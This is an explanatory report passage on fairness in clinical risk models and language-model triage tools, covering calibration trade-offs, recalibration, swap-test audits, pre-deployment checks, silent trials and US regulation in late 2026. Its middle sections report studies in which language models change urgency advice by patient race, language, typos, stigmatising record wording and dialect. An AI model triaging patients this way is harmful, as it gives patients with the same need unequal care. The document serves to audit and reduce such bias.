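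### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Adding race to the bowel cancer model improved calibration but widened the largest gap in false alarm rates between groups from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. Better modelling would not have removed this conflict entirely. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that when prevalence differs between groups and prediction is imperfect, scores can't be calibrated within each group and also have the same average across groups for ill people and the same average across groups for healthy people.

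The proof takes a few lines. Let μ be a group's prevalence, x the average score of its healthy members and y the average score of its ill members. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of people who are ill, so

(1 − μ)x + μy = μ

Balanced errors require x and y to be the same in both groups. At 10% prevalence, the equation becomes x = 0.111(1 − y). At 20%, it becomes x = 0.25(1 − y). Both equations hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which would make the model perfect.

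Strictly, this concerns average scores. Two groups' error rates can match at one threshold by chance, but not at every threshold, because the average scores would then match too. However, *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) shows that a model can be calibrated within groups and have the same AUC in each. It argues that calibration should come first for risk scores.

That seems right when a doctor and a patient weigh a treatment against its side effects. A 10% treatment threshold makes little sense if the actual risk is 20% for some patients with a 10% estimate. Forcing equal error rates on a risk score would mean treating people with the same risk differently, and it made calibration worse in the X-ray models of the last section.

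Error rates matter more than calibration when the tool's result alone decides what happens next. If an eye test sends home everyone with a negative result, nobody weighs a probability, and a patient whose disease was missed may wait a year for the next test. The false-negative rate in each group then measures the harm directly.

Calibration gaps can also lead to missed care when a programme ranks patients for scarce places. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* examined a model that predicts emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays. Its predictions were far too high for everyone, again because of how the developers had balanced the training data. At the same score, Black and Hispanic patients went into hospital more often than White patients, so the inflated predictions were slightly better calibrated for them. But a programme that fills its places from the top of the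 list would pass over some of them in favour of White patients with lower real risks. For ranking, the errors need to be equal across groups, even if they are large.

### Recalibrating and moving the threshold

The simplest recalibration changes only the intercept, as in the Kawasaki model, and corrects predictions that are too high for everyone or too low for everyone. Changing the slope as well corrects predictions that are too close together or too far apart.

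*Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* tested and recalibrated four diabetes scores in African and European populations, and recalibration removed the systematic error in all four. The choice of score still mattered, because after recalibration FINDRISK was the most accurate among African migrants and in a Swedish programme but the least accurate in Soweto.

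A separate correction for a small group can be worse than no correction. Suppose the clinic in the 8% example has outcomes for 50 patients from the group, ten of them ill. The true prevalence could plausibly be between 9% and 31%, which puts the woman's corrected risk between 7% and 26%. With 1,000 patients, her corrected risk would be between about 14% and 19%. Khor and colleagues also tried a separate model for each racial group. The AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.68 for both Hispanic and Asian patients, probably because the groups were too small. Si and colleagues warn that separate models can widen inequality for this reason. Pooling all patients, as Tan and colleagues did in their intensive-care experiment, avoids small samples, but the majority then determines the correction.

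*Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record–Based Clinical Practice* (Hong, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that the PREVENT equations modestly underestimated risk at Duke and that local adaptation barely improved calibration. Among the veterans, recalibrating PREVENT closed only part of the gap for Black patients.

Harris and colleagues suggest that the reason is how PREVENT adjusts for people who die of something else before they can have a heart attack. It puts all such deaths into one category, whose mix of causes reflects the people in the original studies. Where more people die of overdoses and injuries and fewer of cancer, the adjustment would be wrong in a way that varies with age, and changing the model's intercept or slope couldn't fix it. Nobody has tested this directly, and the predicted direction is doubtful. Harris and colleagues expect PREVENT to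 underestimate heart risk in these populations, but more deaths from other causes would, other things being equal, leave fewer people to have heart attacks and make its estimates too high.

A clinic can change the treatment threshold instead of the estimates. Treating patients in the 20% group once their estimated risk reaches 4.7% has the same effect as correcting everyone's risk estimate. This requires the same information, including an accurate prevalence figure, and the clinic has to know which group each patient belongs to.

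Lowering one threshold for everyone doesn't have the same effect. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* (Wright, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) examined 36,430 patients in Tennessee who were not taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. At the usual 7.5% threshold, the older equations recommended a statin for 9,541 patients and the newer PREVENT equations for 2,079. Recommendations fell by 81.2% among Black patients and 78.2% overall. Some of that drop was probably appropriate, since the older equations overestimated risk.

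Some cardiologists have proposed lowering the threshold to between 3% and 5% to make up for the fall. At 3%, recommendations rose by 32.7% among White patients compared with the older equations but fell by 4.7% among Black patients, leaving a wider gap than the previous threshold did.

Correcting for race also requires data on race, and Medicare has begun to collect less of it. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) describes what happened after Medicare stopped collecting some race and ethnicity data in July 2025. Medicare rates dialysis centres by comparing patient deaths with the number it expects, and race used to be part of that calculation. Without race, thousands of centres could look better or worse even though their care is the same, and patients may rely on the ratings to choose a centre.

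## Do language models fail underserved patients in the same ways?

The repairs for calibration gaps assume that a model predicts one outcome and gives a score that a clinic can adjust. A chatbot or triage assistant built on a large language model usually does neither. Its developers trained it to continue text from a wide range of sources, and then to give answers that people rated highly. An auditor therefore has no single label to check, such as the cost label that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, and no development hospital to compare with the place of use.

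Language models still face distribution shift, but it enters through the text. Patients differ in their spelling, phrasing and language, and earlier clinicians may have described them in the record with more or less sympathy. Language models may handle changed data better than older models do. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in emergency triage and found language models more robust to distribution shift and missing data. But an average over all patients can't show whether a model is biased by sex and race together, which the study also tested.

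### The swap test

Most of the evidence comes from swap tests. A researcher sends a model the same case twice with one detail changed, such as the patient's race, and compares the advice. Economists used the same method on employers two decades ago, with CVs that differed only in the applicant's name.

US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. If f is the level a model assigns, the gap between the Black and White versions of the same cases is

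gap = average of [f(Black version) − f(White version)]

A negative gap means that the Black versions got more urgent care on average. Suppose the model rates the Black version one level more urgent in 8 of 100 cases and one level less urgent in 3. The flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changed, is 11%, and the gap is (−8 + 3)/100 = −0.05.

Some flips are noise. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, on 352 children's emergency visits. They ran each case five times before changing anything, and dropped one model because it gave the same answer all five times in under 4% of cases.

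They then added one line of background to each case and told the models to ignore such details. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, saying that the family spoke English changed the triage level in 19% of cases, and saying that they needed an interpreter changed it in 26%. Much of the effect came from adding any line at all. The two lines differed more in the direction of the changes. The English line made 14% of cases less urgent and 5% more urgent, while the interpreter line made 9% less urgent and 17% more urgent.

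Larger models were not reliably steadier. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model tested, changed its answer after 41% of all the added lines, compared with 16% for Qwen2.5-7B. Further training on triage cases cut the smaller model's rate to 5%. After that training, it still rated every child as more urgent when the researchers added an active seizure, so it had not stopped responding to new information.

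### Race labels in teams of models

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding, hoping the copies will correct each other's mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether discussion also removes bias. They took 120 real cases from a Boston emergency department and made versions that differed by one word, such as "Black" or "White" before "male". Five copies of a model answered separately, exchanged answers over two rounds, and passed them to a final step that set the triage level.

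The team ran five open models three times in each of four layouts, which determined whose answers each copy received. In 57 of the 60 runs, the average triage level was more urgent for the Black versions, and in the other three there was no difference. The gaps were small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level. With Llama 3.3 in one layout, 14 of 360 pairs got different levels, and the Black version's level was more urgent in all 14. Most comparisons for Hispanic and Asian patients differed in the same direction.

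Such a consistent direction is hard to attribute to chance, although the 60 runs are not independent because they all reused the same 120 cases. The claim that every model has a layout that amplifies the bias is weaker, since one of the combinations the paper counts as amplifying had a gap of −0.025 both before and after the discussion.

Removing race from the text of the final step barely changed the gap, because the copies' triage numbers already reflected it. Telling every copy to set stereotypes aside made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing race from what every copy received eliminated the gap by design and left accuracy about the same, but this works only when the text states race explicitly.

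### What the record says about a patient

In an *npj Digital Medicine* paper of October 2026, Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas instead judged models by what later happened to the patients. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they used records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Massachusetts to pair patients who had looked about equally ill on arrival, then asked three open models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate. Given only neutral clinical information, all three models did well above chance.

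The researchers then added 18 kinds of detail to the records, over 221,556 comparisons. Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that a history of frequent emergency visits caused harmful shifts in every model and at both hospitals. Adding that history made the model switch from the patient whose condition later worsened to the other patient in as many as 9.4% of comparisons, and adding a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in as many as 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

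Stigmatising wording did more damage than neutral wording in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Tone doesn't explain the whole difference, because one pair compared "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which are different medical situations that a good doctor would treat differently. Still, the patient later deteriorated, so moving them down the queue was a mistake whatever the reason. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) also found that stigmatising language in clinical notes skews models' decisions.

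Underserved patients probably get labels such as "frequent visitor" more often, since people without a regular doctor have fewer other places to go. A model could then disadvantage them without any reference to race or income. The study doesn't measure this, because the researchers added the details themselves instead of counting which patients really had them.

### How patients write

Chatbots that answer patients directly rely on the patient's own words. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages in nine ways without changing the medical facts. Typos and extra spaces imitated the writing of people with limited English or little experience with computers. With typos, the four models changed their advice on whether to manage a problem at home about 7 percentage points more often than with the original messages. Extra spaces increased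 advice to seek less care by about 4 points and led to about 7% more errors for women than for men.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, compared five models with ten physicians on original cases and on versions rewritten to change the patient's gender or make the tone more colourful or more uncertain. GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority advice 91.7% of the time on the original cases, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%), but its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the tone was colourful. Because a rewrite might accidentally change a case's medical content, the team also separately analysed the cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. In those cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and that of two other models fell by 13 or more.

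Low income and culture can also show in how patients describe their illness. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in the voices of a clinician, a patient under financial strain, and a patient who described illness through family and tradition. Twelve open models answered correctly 63.5% of the time for the clinical voice, 54.6% for the financially strained one and 53.1% for the cultural one.

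In one case, the patient in the clinical version had no hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease, a form of dementia. In the cultural version, the patient said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of the 11 models chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations.

The patients' versions differed from the clinical ones in more than voice. They were over twice as long, and most added details such as home remedies. Three physicians checked 100 of the cases and found no missing or altered facts, but rated the cultural voice the least realistic. Eighty-four of the financially strained versions happened to include the whole original case word for word, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower. Extra talk about money and work seems to distract the models, even when no information is missing.

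Telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke narrowed the gap by only 14%. Having each model turn the patient's story into a clinical summary and then answer from the summary cut the gap from 9.8 points to 4.7. However, the summaries sometimes contained plausible but invented details, which is a serious fault in a medical record.

### The same symptoms in six languages

In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) sent Gemini 3.5 Flash a message describing a 38-year-old with a two-week headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. These symptoms can come from a tension headache or from dangerous pressure in the skull. Wong wrote the message in six languages and ran each version 30 times, with and without a sentence placing the patient in the United States. The table shows how often the model recommended an emergency room.

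| Language of the message | No location given | Patient in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The model rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language, between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10. When it translated the Japanese message into English before answering, it recommended an emergency room 37% of the time, so it could process the Japanese. Wong concludes that the model infers the patient's country from the language and applies that country's habits. An English message that placed the patient in Tokyo led to an emergency room recommendation only 7% of the time.

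Advice to see a clinic first may suit somebody in Tokyo. The risk is to a Hindi speaker in San Francisco who gets advice meant for India. But language can't matter only as a clue to the patient's country, because then the right-hand column would be about the same from top to bottom, and it ranges from 40% to 97%. The experiment covers one model and one case, and no doctor judged which advice was right.

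Dialect is harder to study because researchers have to produce it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) used a language model to translate health questions into African American Vernacular English, then had people correct the results. One result was "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days", which may not resemble what many Black patients would type. Different cues for the same group also led to inconsistent conclusions, so findings about how models respond to dialect or to the word "Black" may not hold for Black patients.

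### Why do the directions disagree?

In these experiments, models rated some cases as more urgent when the patient was described as "Black" or needed an interpreter, while a record of frequent visits, untidy typing and a message in Hindi led to less care. One possible explanation is that developers train models not to discriminate against named groups, and the training overcorrects. "17 visits in the past 12 months" doesn't name a group, so it wouldn't trigger this correction. Wang and colleagues' finding that warnings about stereotypes widened the gap fits this explanation, but none of the experiments tested it.

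The UT Southwestern study found no harm from race, but this doesn't contradict the Boston result. The researchers added details to the summary of the patient who later got worse and counted how often that patient lost priority. If the word "Black" raised a patient's priority slightly, this count would not show it.

The choice of model matters at least as much as which demographic detail is added. In the children's triage test, adding demographic details made one version of Google's medical model MedGemma rate 31% of cases less urgent and 9% more urgent, while the figures for another medical model, MedLLaMA2, were 0.6% and 9.9%. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models' recommendations differed by race, housing and income without medical justification,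 mostly towards more urgent or more invasive care for marginalised patients. A hospital can't assume that a bias found in one model will appear, or have the same direction, in the model it buys. None of these triage experiments included the strongest models of late 2026.

The two studies of patients' wording also seem to conflict, but a model could err towards too little care for some patients and too much for others. The studies used different models and measured different errors. The 2025 study found changes towards less care, while the 2026 study found care that physicians thought unnecessary.

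Whether extra urgency for Black patients is a harm depends on the baseline. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes an audit of 5.3 million emergency visits in the Kaiser Permanente system. Staff gave 28.9% of patients too high a priority and 3.3% too low a priority, and they made the second error about 19% more often for Black patients than for White ones. A model that rated Black patients slightly more urgent might offset some of the cases where priority was too low, or it might only add to those where it was too high. Wang and colleagues count it as a harm either way, because care should depend on need. No nurse acted on these models' answers, so the experiments show gaps between versions of a case but can't show a reversal for patients.

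### Have the benefits reached underserved groups?

The randomised trial of AI Consult in Kenya, which found better decisions but no measurable gain for patients, remains the best test of a language model in clinics with few resources. It was too small to show whether poorer patients, or those who spoke another language at home, gained less than others. The tool worked from notes written by the officers, a step similar to the rewriting that halved the gap between voices, and people who type their symptoms into a chatbot at home don't have that help.

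Reviews of triage tools offer little more. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, examined 27 studies of AI and remote triage published through 2025. In four studies of adults in emergency departments, AI models predicted critical illness with a combined AUC of 0.874. However, the review's equity findings were projected from assumptions rather than observed.

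A free chatbot available at any hour could help people who have no doctor to ask, but only if they can understand its answers. *Dr. Bias* (2025) simulated medical questions from patients of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. The models gave Indigenous and intersex patients advice that was more complex and harder to read, a difference that a test comparing only triage levels would miss.

### What swap tests miss

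A swap test changes the patient's group in the text and holds the symptoms fixed, but real groups of patients often have different symptoms. Suppose a model catches 90% of heart attacks with typical symptoms and 60% of those without, regardless of the patient's sex. If 80% of men's heart attacks are typical and only 50% of women's are, the model catches 84% of the men's and 75% of the women's. Changing "man" to "woman" in the text would not change the model's output, so it would pass the test despite a nine-point gap in sensitivity.

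This kind of test can also miss bias in the training labels. The model whose answers changed least in the test by Aljohani and colleagues had learned from about 117,000 cases with triage levels that nurses had assigned. If nurses underestimate how sick some children are, a model trained on their decisions can repeat the error while giving the same answer whatever the stated race. Training a language model on a hospital's own records brings back the label problem that language models seemed to avoid.

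Deleting a group's name from the text leaves other clues to membership. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 such clues, each in a favourable and an unfavourable form, and found that they led to discriminatory triage. Some of them, such as arrival by ambulance, a recent hospital stay or danger at home, can be good medical reasons to see a patient sooner, so a changed answer isn't always a biased one. Someone with clinical knowledge has to decide which changes are legitimate before the rest are counted as bias.

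Comparing real patients avoids some of these problems. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* gave a language model the notes of two real children at a time and asked which was sicker. When the pair was an infant and an adolescent, the model was right nearly 90% of the time if the infant was sicker, but about half the time if the adolescent was. This gap would be hard to find with a swap test, because the same symptoms can mean different things at different ages.

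Real pairs need a trustworthy record of who was sicker, though. In 29,447 pairs where the hospital admitted only one child, the nurses' triage levels ranked that child as sicker 91% of the time, and the model did so 85% of the time. But the doctors who decided on admission may have known the nurses' levels, which would inflate the nurses' accuracy. The model might also have been right in some pairs where it picked the child who was sent home.

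## Which checks before deployment would have caught these failures?

Most of the failures on record would have shown up in a fairly simple comparison between patient groups before deployment, although testing a language model on real patients takes more work than swapping a word in a case description.

| Failure | Check that would have exposed it | Data needed | Did the data exist at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
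| The care-management score ranked sicker Black patients too low | Plot illness, blood pressure and blood sugar against the score, by race, at the enrolment threshold | Scores, race, diagnoses and laboratory results | Yes, in the hospital's own records |
| Skin models missed cancers on dark skin | Measure sensitivity by skin tone | Biopsied lesions on dark skin | In hospital archives, but in no public test set before 2022 |
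| Fairness gaps appeared at a new hospital | Run a silent trial and measure sensitivity by group at the threshold in use | Live inputs and later diagnoses from the new hospital | Not until that hospital collected them |
| Records counted untested patients as healthy | Compare the model with outcomes from a random or fully tested sample | Tests on patients whom doctors had not tested | No, somebody had to order the tests |
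| Eye-screening software in Thailand rejected a fifth of photographs | Count unusable images at each clinic | Photographs taken under normal clinic conditions | Yes, nurses already took them |
| A breast cancer model without race underestimated Black women's risk | Draw a calibration curve for each group | Predictions, race and six years of outcomes | Yes, for 931,186 women |

Three of these checks needed no new data, and the one for the care-management score needed few patients. If the number of chronic conditions among patients near the enrolment threshold has a standard deviation of 2.5, comparing 100 Black patients with 100 White patients would detect a true difference of one condition 80% of the time. Obermeyer and colleagues found a difference of about that size. The hospital had roughly 260 Black patients above the threshold.

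The Thai check would have taken even less work because it needed no diagnoses. Google's team could have run the software's quality filter on 100 ordinary photographs from each clinic. At a clinic where the filter rejected 21% of photographs overall, that sample would have given an estimate within about eight percentage points of the true rate.

Missing labels are the hardest problem to catch, because the labels don't exist until a doctor orders tests for people with no clear medical reason to be tested. A hospital that won't pay for those tests can't know how many cases its model misses.

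### The order of work

A hospital should begin by writing down who will act on the tool's output, what they will do, and which group the tool is supposed to help. The goal should be specific enough that evaluators know what to count, such as "Raise the share of our uninsured diabetic patients who get a yearly eye test from 40% to 60%" rather than "Improve diabetic eye care." A promise to allocate care better would need a different measure, such as whether patients with the same score are equally healthy across groups.

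The evaluators then choose the groups, including combinations of characteristics. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Its AUC looked similar for all patients (0.89) and Black patients (0.86). The area under the precision-recall curve, however, was 0.61 overall, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. This measure summarises what share of flagged patients die as the hospital lowers the threshold to catch more deaths.

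Part of that fall comes from the measure, which tends to be lower where deaths are rarer. A model that ranked patients at random would score about the same as the death rate, which was 13% overall and 9% among Black patients. A significance test still found that the model performed better for White patients than for Black patients. Evaluating the model only by sex and race separately would have missed the low figure for Black women.

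Pre-deployment tests should also report results separately for patients with gaps in their records. Roller and colleagues tested a triage model on ambulance records from a German emergency department. It caught 86% of the most urgent cases overall, but 67% among patients with no recorded age. Some of these patients may have arrived alone or been unable to answer questions. The figures are rough, since a manual check suggested that about 30% of the department's triage labels were wrong.

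The hospital should choose its measures and pass marks before it sees any results, because a buyer who has already settled on a tool will be tempted to set the pass mark just below the tool's score. For an eye test that sends people home, the hospital might require a sensitivity of at least 85% in every group, no group doing worse than it does now, and no more than 5% unusable images at any clinic. For a risk estimate, it would set a maximum calibration gap instead. These numbers are judgements about acceptable harm, so people from the underserved group should help set them.

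A hospital has to test a model on its own patients. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUC fell from above 0.95 on public datasets to about 0.70 in use across several hospitals. Its AUC was 0.94 for Asian patients and much lower for White patients, so a hospital can't guess from general knowledge which group a model will work poorly for.

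The last step, which evaluators often skip, is to compare the tool with current care in each group. Without that baseline, the hospital can't recognise a reversal.

### What a silent trial adds

A hospital can do much of this with stored records, but those are tidier than the data a model receives in use. For example, a blood result that reached the ward at noon may be recorded under the time the nurse drew the blood. In a silent trial, the model runs on live patients at the new site, and the hospital stores every output without showing it to clinicians. Once the outcomes are known, the hospital calculates sensitivity by group at the threshold it plans to use. Conteh and colleagues describe DEPLOYR, a system for running models inside hospital records, and report that models performed differently on live patients than in retrospective tests.

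*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a log of every prediction that BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure, made across 212 admissions to an intensive care unit in Bern. The log showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were at the bedside anyway, and the hospital stopped sending those. The hospital found this after switching the model on, but a silent trial can reveal this kind of problem beforehand.

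Nobody at the bedside had noticed the other problem, which was that BEACON's risk estimate fell as the latest laboratory result aged from under two hours to over 22, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. The model seems to have treated a lack of recent tests as a sign of lower risk. If doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of illness, such a model would give that group lower risk estimates for that reason alone. Noori and colleagues did not test this, and with only 64 women in the pilot, they could hardly have compared sensitivity even between men and women.

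The hospital also has to decide how to count patients for whom the model gives no answer. The Thai eye-screening system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases in its later study. Suppose a clinic's camera produces unreadable images for 21% of patients, and the disease is as common among them as among the rest. Of 100 sight-threatening cases, the system reads 79 and catches 72. The clinic's sensitivity is 72% if the patients with unreadable images never see a specialist, but may be higher than 91% if they all do.

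During a silent trial, clinicians work without the model, so the hospital can compare their performance with the model's on the same patients. Suppose clinicians find 70 of the underserved group's 100 cases and the model flags 62. Replacing the clinicians' judgement with the model would mean finding eight fewer cases. But if 20 of the model's 62 are cases the clinicians missed, using it as a second opinion could raise the total to as many as 90, provided that clinicians act on its correct flags and keep their own correct diagnoses when it disagrees.

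### How many patients does it take?

Suppose a hospital expects a sensitivity of about 85% in an underserved group and wants to estimate it to within five percentage points. The usual formula for the number of true cases is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin of error and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. With p = 0.85 and d = 0.05, n is 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0025, or about 196 cases.

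If 5% of the group has the disease, 196 cases require 3,920 patients from that group. If the group makes up 10% of the hospital's patients, the trial must enroll about 39,200 people. A hospital that sees 100 eligible patients a day would need 13 months to enroll them. Getting the same precision for just the women in the group would take over two years.

The trial would also measure the gap between this group and everyone else almost as precisely. At the same prevalence, the other 35,280 patients would include about 1,760 cases, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. The margin of error for the gap is about 5.3 points.

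The hospital can test the model on about 400 records instead of 39,200, because sensitivity depends only on people who have the disease. It can search several years of records for 196 confirmed cases in the group and run the model on those. Another 196 or so healthy patients give the false-positive rate to about the same precision, if that rate is near 15%. However, the sample contains only cases that doctors found, which can make the model look better than it is in a group that doctors undertest. Old records may also come from a scanner or laboratory test that the hospital no longer uses.

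### What a small clinic can do

A clinic with 4,000 patients would have about 20 cases in the same group. The margin of error around a sensitivity of 85% would be about 16 points, which is too wide to certify a tool but narrow enough to detect a severe failure. The clinic could agree in advance to reject the tool if it misses seven or more of the 20 cases.

| True sensitivity in the group | Chance that the clinic rejects the tool |
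|---|---|
| 85% | 2% |
| 75% | 21% |
| 50% | 94% |

This rule would almost certainly have stopped DeepDerm, which caught 23% of the cancers on dark skin, but it would usually have let through a tool that was ten points worse than promised. A pass is therefore not proof that a tool is fair.

Ten similar clinics with the same equipment could also reach 200 cases by pooling theirs. The pooled figure can hide one clinic's poor camera, so each clinic should still count its own unusable images. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) offers a checklist for auditing a tool before buying it, sample contract clauses, and a tiered approach for small health systems and for safety-net systems, which mostly serve patients with little money or insurance. Much of this shifts work to the vendor. That seems fair because a vendor can test once for a thousand clinics,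 but the patients in the vendor's test may not resemble a clinic's own.

Most small clinics cannot run a full silent trial. According to Conteh and colleagues, DEPLOYR needed cloud computing, specialised software libraries, and ethics approval for access to the data warehouse. Even large hospitals often skip simpler tests. The review cites two national surveys, in which 44% of hospitals and 57% of adopters, respectively, checked their models for bias.

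### Finding groups that nobody named

All of these checks need somebody to name the groups. Other methods search for failing groups without being told where to look. One of the best known is DOMINO, published in 2022. In a test on 1,235 known groups, it correctly identified 36%, 12 percentage points better than earlier methods.

Bissoto and colleagues, whose paper on hidden subgroups came out in October 2026, used a simplified version of DOMINO on their model for enlarged hearts. An outside model that had learned from general images and captions turned each X-ray into a list of numbers describing what it looks like. The method then combined this description with the heart model's prediction and sorted the X-rays into groups that were alike in both. It does this by choosing the groups that maximise

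Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here Sⱼ is group j, zᵢ is the description of image i, ŷᵢ is the heart model's prediction for it, and γ sets how much the predictions count. With γ at zero, the method would group images by appearance alone. The original DOMINO also used the correct diagnoses, but Bissoto and colleagues left those out so a hospital could sort new patients into groups before their diagnoses are known.

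They found 15 groups, with between 223 and 4,354 images each. The heart model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across them, compared with 80% to 94% across 17 named groups such as women, Black patients and people over 60. The model did poorly in two groups that few auditors would have thought to check. In one, made up largely of men with a high body mass index, it caught about 10% of enlarged hearts, against 47% overall. In the other, which had unusually many patients who needed an interpreter, it caught 37%.

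To test whether the method finds real problems, the team added a vertical line or a hospital tag mostly to X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, so that a new model would learn these marks as shortcuts. The method separated all four combinations of the marks. An auditor who knew about only one mark would have missed most of the gap.

The wide range of results on the real X-rays needs careful interpretation because the heart model's own predictions help form the groups. A group of high-scoring images will almost inevitably have high sensitivity. In one such group, the model flagged nearly everything, with a sensitivity of 98% and a false-positive rate of 98%. That group was also the only one whose AUC differed significantly from the rest. Many of the other gaps may therefore come from scores that are too low for the shared threshold, and recalibration could narrow those gaps.

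A hospital may also struggle to say who is in a failing group. Two groups had similar descriptions but differed by 24 points in sensitivity, and the team could not link several groups to anything in the records, so a doctor has to look through a group's images and work out what they have in common. When the team replaced the outside model with one trained on medical images, the gaps were about as large but the groups were different. The new groups included one of older patients with a sensitivity of 17%, and the link with body mass index disappeared.

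If the model does poorly on a group of patients, the hospital can send them to a specialist instead of relying on the model, even before it knows the cause. Retraining is less certain to help. The team retrained the heart model to do better on a group that contained many pacemakers, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on ill and healthy patients) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on X-rays with pacemakers, but there were only 200 of these X-rays, so the gain could be chance.

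These methods can supplement tests on named groups but can't replace them. A hospital that promised to help Black patients still has to report how well the tool works for Black patients.

### Who has to check in December 2026?

No US law requires every clinical AI tool to pass a test of how well it performs in each patient group before use. Legal duties depend on what the tool is, who made it and who uses it, and the federal government has narrowed several of them this year.

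The FDA reviews tools that count as medical devices before companies can sell them, and it sets many of the conditions one type of device at a time. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists a new final order classifying software that analyses pictures from a swallowed camera, with special controls for risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. The FDA first applied that classification in December 2023 and took nearly three years to write it into the regulations. Many prediction tools inside electronic health records never reach the agency, and in January 2026 it loosened its guidance on decision-support software, which leaves more of them outside device review.

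The regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids hospitals, clinics and insurers that take federal health money from using patient care decision support tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability (reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*). They must also make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The ban took effect on 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025).

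The rule covers much more than AI. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists formulas, calculators and the software insurers use to review treatment requests, and Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* adds paper flowcharts for triage. But the National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* notes that the definition excludes many other tools and that the rule's effect depends largely on how much effort the government considers reasonable.

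The duty to look for problems also depends on a tool's inputs, which is a serious weakness. The care-management score used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to examine it for those. Race was not an input, so that part of the rule would not have led the hospital to compare Black and White patients. The general ban still applied, and DLA Piper (2024) thought that its "know or should know" standard could support investigations of hidden bias. A hospital that buys a cost-based score today would struggle to claim it had no warning.

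The Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the rule by investigating individual organisations. On one day in September 2026, HHS announced that the office had found violations of Section 1557 in Duke's medical school admissions (HHS, 2026) and announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over the care of a deaf patient (HHS, 2026). Neither case involved a decision tool. Such investigations usually start after somebody has been harmed, and patients whom a score has ranked too low rarely know that the score exists.

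HHS has also changed what it counts as discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers the final rule, which drops the disparate impact standard. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others, whatever the intent, as the cost-based score did. The decision-tool rule is a separate regulation and still stands, but it's uncertain whether HHS will now pursue a hospital over unequal results alone.

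A third set of rules made software companies supply the information hospitals need for such checks. Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software that offers a predictive tool have had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including its training data, known risks and performance. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, describes these facts as a "nutrition label" that covered validation across demographic groups. The rules also required developers to manage the risks of their tools.

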